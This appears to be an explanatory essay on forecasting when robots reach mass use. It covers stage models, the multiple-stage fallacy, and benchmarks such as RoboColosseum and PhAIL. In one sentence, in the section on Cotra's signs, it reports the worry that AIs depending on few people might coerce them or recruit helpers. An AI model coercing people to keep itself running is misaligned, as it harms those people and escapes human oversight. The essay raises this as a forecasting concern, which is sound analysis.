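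Better hardware alone brings the slow forecast forward by only three years, because software then becomes the bottleneck. Speeding up both hardware and software brings it forward by 12 years. A forecaster who expects slow progress should therefore change their mind much more in response to AI that helps design robot bodies than to AI that only controls them.

Any one slow input adds at least eight years to the fast view's forecast, but that doesn't make the slow view the safe choice. If each input were independently as likely to take its fast value as its slow one, there would be 16 equally likely combinations. One gives 10 years, two give 40, and the median is between 28 and 29.

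The total also depends on how much the stages overlap. If companies expanded production while still making the robots reliable, and the two stages overlapped completely, the slow total would fall from 40 years to 30. Cotra expects a lot of this kind of overlap. The model also leaves out feedback between stages. Robots in use collect data that could shorten the skill stage, but they might also reveal faults that send engineers back to the hardware stage.

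### Multiplying probabilities

A forecaster can instead pick a deadline, list everything that has to happen before it, and multiply the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* for AI that can do nearly any human task at a competitive cost. They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They put the chance of cheap, good robots at 60%, of a way for AI to learn faster than people at 40%, and of running costs below $25 an hour at 16%. The product of all ten was 0.4%.

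Even if cheap, good robots were certain, the product would still be only about 0.7%, so the robot step isn't the main reason the figure is so low. But physical work also lowers the estimate for learning, because the authors expect AI to need a lot of slow practice in the real world.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average as if every number had to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is one half, because a high number can make up for a low one.

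The fast view allots 3, 2 and 5 years to three successive stages. Suppose each has an even chance of finishing within its allotted time. Multiplying those chances gives a 12.5% chance that all three finish on time, but this understates the chance of mass use within ten years, because quick scaling can make up for slow software. If early and late finishes were equally likely and equally large, that chance would be 50%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since a two-year stage can run ten years late but can finish at most two years early.

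Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they don't assume every AI will merely equal the brain, and that their method allows for progress in one area helping another. Similarly, when a reader objects that the steps are correlated, they agree, and say that their 46% estimate for producing enough chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps.

This is correct in principle, and it can make a large difference. Suppose three steps, software, good hands and mass production, each have a 50% chance on their own. If success with the software raises the chance of good hands to 70%, and success with both raises the chance of mass production to 80%, the chance of achieving all three is 28% instead of 12.5%.

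It is hard to make those adjustments large enough. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the usual error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that even people who know to assume the earlier steps succeeded adjust their estimates too little, because they are only imagining that success. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that anyone unwilling to give very high probabilities can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%, compared with about 60% if each step is at 95%.

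*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. A forecaster who gives each of five independent routes to self-sufficient AI a 13% chance will conclude that it is slightly more likely than not, even if a more careful forecaster would give most of those routes 2%.

### A test for each assumption

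Arguments about method can't settle how long each stage will take. Each input suggests a test that could provide evidence:

| Input | Test | Result that would favour a short time |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Blind trials in homes that were not in the training data | Robots finish most chores, including unfamiliar ones |
| Hardware | The same robot under human control and under software control | People can do the job through the robot at a useful speed |
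| Reliability | Runs lasting weeks, with a record of every failure and every human intervention | The hours between them grow quickly |
| Scaling | A count of unsubsidised sales and repeat orders | Customers who have used the robots buy more |

In the model, a robot could pass the first test in 2029 without giving a slow forecaster any reason to change their date for mass use, even though new demonstrations of skill usually get the most attention.

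### Unfamiliar homes

In a blind trial, the person judging the robot doesn't know whose software is running. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced a version in which evaluators choose their own tasks and places, run two models one after the other, and say which did better. It collected over 600 such comparisons of seven models, all on the same type of robot arm.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended the idea to several types of robot. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they made 5,699 comparisons between pairs of models at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices, libraries and food courts. They hired full-time operators because volunteers are hard to keep. Both models in each pair had the same robot, objects, instruction and time limit, and neither got any extra training for the task.

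None of the models could finish the tasks reliably. Three general AI systems did about as well as the five models made for robots. This is some evidence that progress in general AI helps with physical tasks more than Claude's trouble with the beach ball suggested, though matching the robot models isn't very impressive when they were unreliable too.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers gave each robot model 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in the place where they would test it, so the robots didn't have to cope with a new place. Even then, no model completed any of the five tasks on a Unitree G1 humanoid. On average, the models got between 13% and 23% of the way.

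RoboColosseum is close to the test forecasters need, but the models' rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A good result on one robot is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. The results may also understate what the leading companies can do, because one of the models, π0.5, was 17 months old when the trials began.

*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that tournaments suit robotics because each trial is expensive and a tournament needs relatively few. But a tournament only ranks models against each other, so a model that breaks half the plates it handles can still win every match if its rivals break more. To measure progress from year to year, testers would also have to record how often robots finish the job, and keep an old model in the competition for comparison.

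Popular tests also attract cheating. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators for RoboArena often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. If they dropped the ones their own model was losing, the ranking would be biased even though the trials were blind.

### The same arm with and without a person

Only a few benchmarks compare software with a person controlling the same robot. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) describes one that his company, Positronic Robotics, built. A single arm with a two-jaw gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A person controlled the arm remotely in 396 of the roughly 990 recorded runs.

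The main score combines speed with success. It is the average time a person needs per item divided by the average time the software needs, with a lost item counted as 240 seconds. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds per item, while the software takes 40 seconds on half the items and loses the other half. The software's average is 140 seconds, so its score is 7%. If only the successes were timed, its score would be 25%.

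The best of four publicly available models was about seven times slower than the remote operators. Both used the same arm and gripper, so the software was clearly the main problem for this job.

*Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a page for a talk about the project, says that the best model achieved 5% of human throughput, or 20 times slower. This probably differs from the earlier figure because the 5% compares the robot with people using their own hands. If so, the software makes the work about seven times slower, and working through the arm makes it about three times slower again.

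Arkhangelskiy also criticises how few trials researchers usually run. In 13 recent papers he surveyed, they typically ran 10 to 20 per condition, and none of the papers gave a margin of error. Even a robot that succeeds in 20 of 25 trials might have a true success rate anywhere from about 61% to 91%. If researchers count only successes and failures, they need 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials for each object to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. He needs far fewer because he compares how long each attempt takes, but the top two models were still too close to tell apart.

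Moving items between bins tests a robot's gripper but barely tests fingers. Rivière and Denain suggest following two benchmarks that demand more precision: an assembly challenge from NIST, the American standards institute, and a cable-routing task from ManipulationNet. If skilled operators also attempted these tasks by remote control with each new robot hand, the results would help researchers tell whether the hand or the software causes a robot's failures. An operator's failure would still be ambiguous, because the remote controls might be at fault.

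The tests should also allow any method, because a task that seems to require a sense of touch may not, as Holson found.

### Hours without help

Most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while robots at work have to keep going for days. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the share of time a robot is running and how often it needs help per operating hour. Another overview, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of a vial-handling robot that may pass a short test and then start dropping caps once its fingers have warmed up. The robot can run all day and still get little done if somebody has to keep rescuing the samples.

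*Habilis-β* (2026) uses a better procedure, in which the robot repeats a job for an hour. It counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. But an hour is short enough that a robot that needs no help could still have a true rate as high as three interventions an hour. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours, and it folded more than 850 napkins without help. By the same reasoning, that is good evidence of less than one intervention every eight hours, though only for folding napkins.

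The best model in Positronic's bin-picking test needed help about once every four minutes. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months and often needed remote control in unusual situations, but a forecaster would need to know the rate.

None of these tests lasts long enough to measure wear. For that, companies would have to publish records from hundreds of robots over thousands of hours. They would also have to list broken parts separately from software failures, because an update may be enough to fix a robot that gets stuck but can't repair a broken finger.

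### Repeat orders

No benchmark measures whether customers find robots worth buying. Shipments are a weak substitute, because they include robots for research, shows and state-owned companies. A repeat order is better evidence, since the customer has already seen how often the robot breaks down and how much supervision it needs.

Suppose a warehouse company buys ten robots for a trial. If it orders 200 more a year later, with its own money and at a price that covers the maker's costs, the robots are probably useful. The price matters because a manufacturer could win repeat orders by selling at a loss.

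The closest available evidence on demand for humanoids comes from specialised machines. Rivière and Denain describe Boston Dynamics' Stretch as fully commercial. But three months of towel folding is too short a period to show how many of DYNA's clients will renew, and Amazon's use of its own robot, Vulcan, isn't evidence of demand from other companies. Humanoid makers could settle much of the argument about demand by publishing the share of customers who order again after a year.

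### The signs Cotra and Lee would watch for

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator asked what in the next two or three years might show whether Cotra's ten-year forecast was on track. For the robot route, Cotra wants a graph of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made. She also mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes around them, an ability she expects to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would move her forecast later.

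Her broadest sign is a fall in the number of people that AI still depends on, including those at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The number also matters to her because, if AIs needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, they might be able to coerce that many or find enough willing helpers.

Lee says he mostly agrees about what to watch, but puts more weight on how much humanoids cost and how easy they are to repair. If the number of humanoids grew rapidly, he would see that as a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing".

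Together, these signs cover all four of the model's inputs, but neither forecaster says how large a change would count. Researchers also have no agreed unit for the quality of a hand, so two honest researchers could draw Cotra's first line with very different slopes. Lee's sign has arguably appeared already, since Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to roughly triple in 2026. But he was talking about cheap, reliable robots that could do most tasks, and many of the robots sold in 2026 are used for entertainment. He could reasonably say that these don't count, though he would have been more convincing if he had excluded them in advance.

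### Questions that let both sides win

The Metaculus question about a robot that learns from video has the same weakness, because optimists and sceptics could both claim that the same robot proved them right. Suppose that in 2029 a company sells a $19,000 robot that can watch a video of someone wiping a table and then do it 60% of the time. An optimist would say the forecast came true, because the robot learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. A sceptic would say that a robot that fails 40% of the time at wiping a table isn't general-purpose.

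It is even unclear which price counts. 1X offers its Neo for $20,000, which just misses the limit, or for $500 a month, which comes to $6,000 in the first year. "Commercially available" could also mean that anyone can buy the robot in a shop, or that only a few hundred people on a waiting list can get one.

A stricter question might be whether a robot sold for under $20,000, including a year of software, will pass an independent test by the end of 2029. Testers would buy the robot and take it to 50 homes its maker has never seen. In each home, they would show it one video of each of ten chores they had kept secret. To pass, it would have to finish at least 90% of the 500 attempts without human help, taking no more than ten times as long as a person. With that many attempts, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home are alike.

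If a fast forecaster gave this a 60% chance and a slow one gave it 5%, a pass would favour the fast forecaster by 12 to 1, but a failure would favour the slow one by only about 2.4 to 1, because the fast forecaster gave failure a 40% chance.
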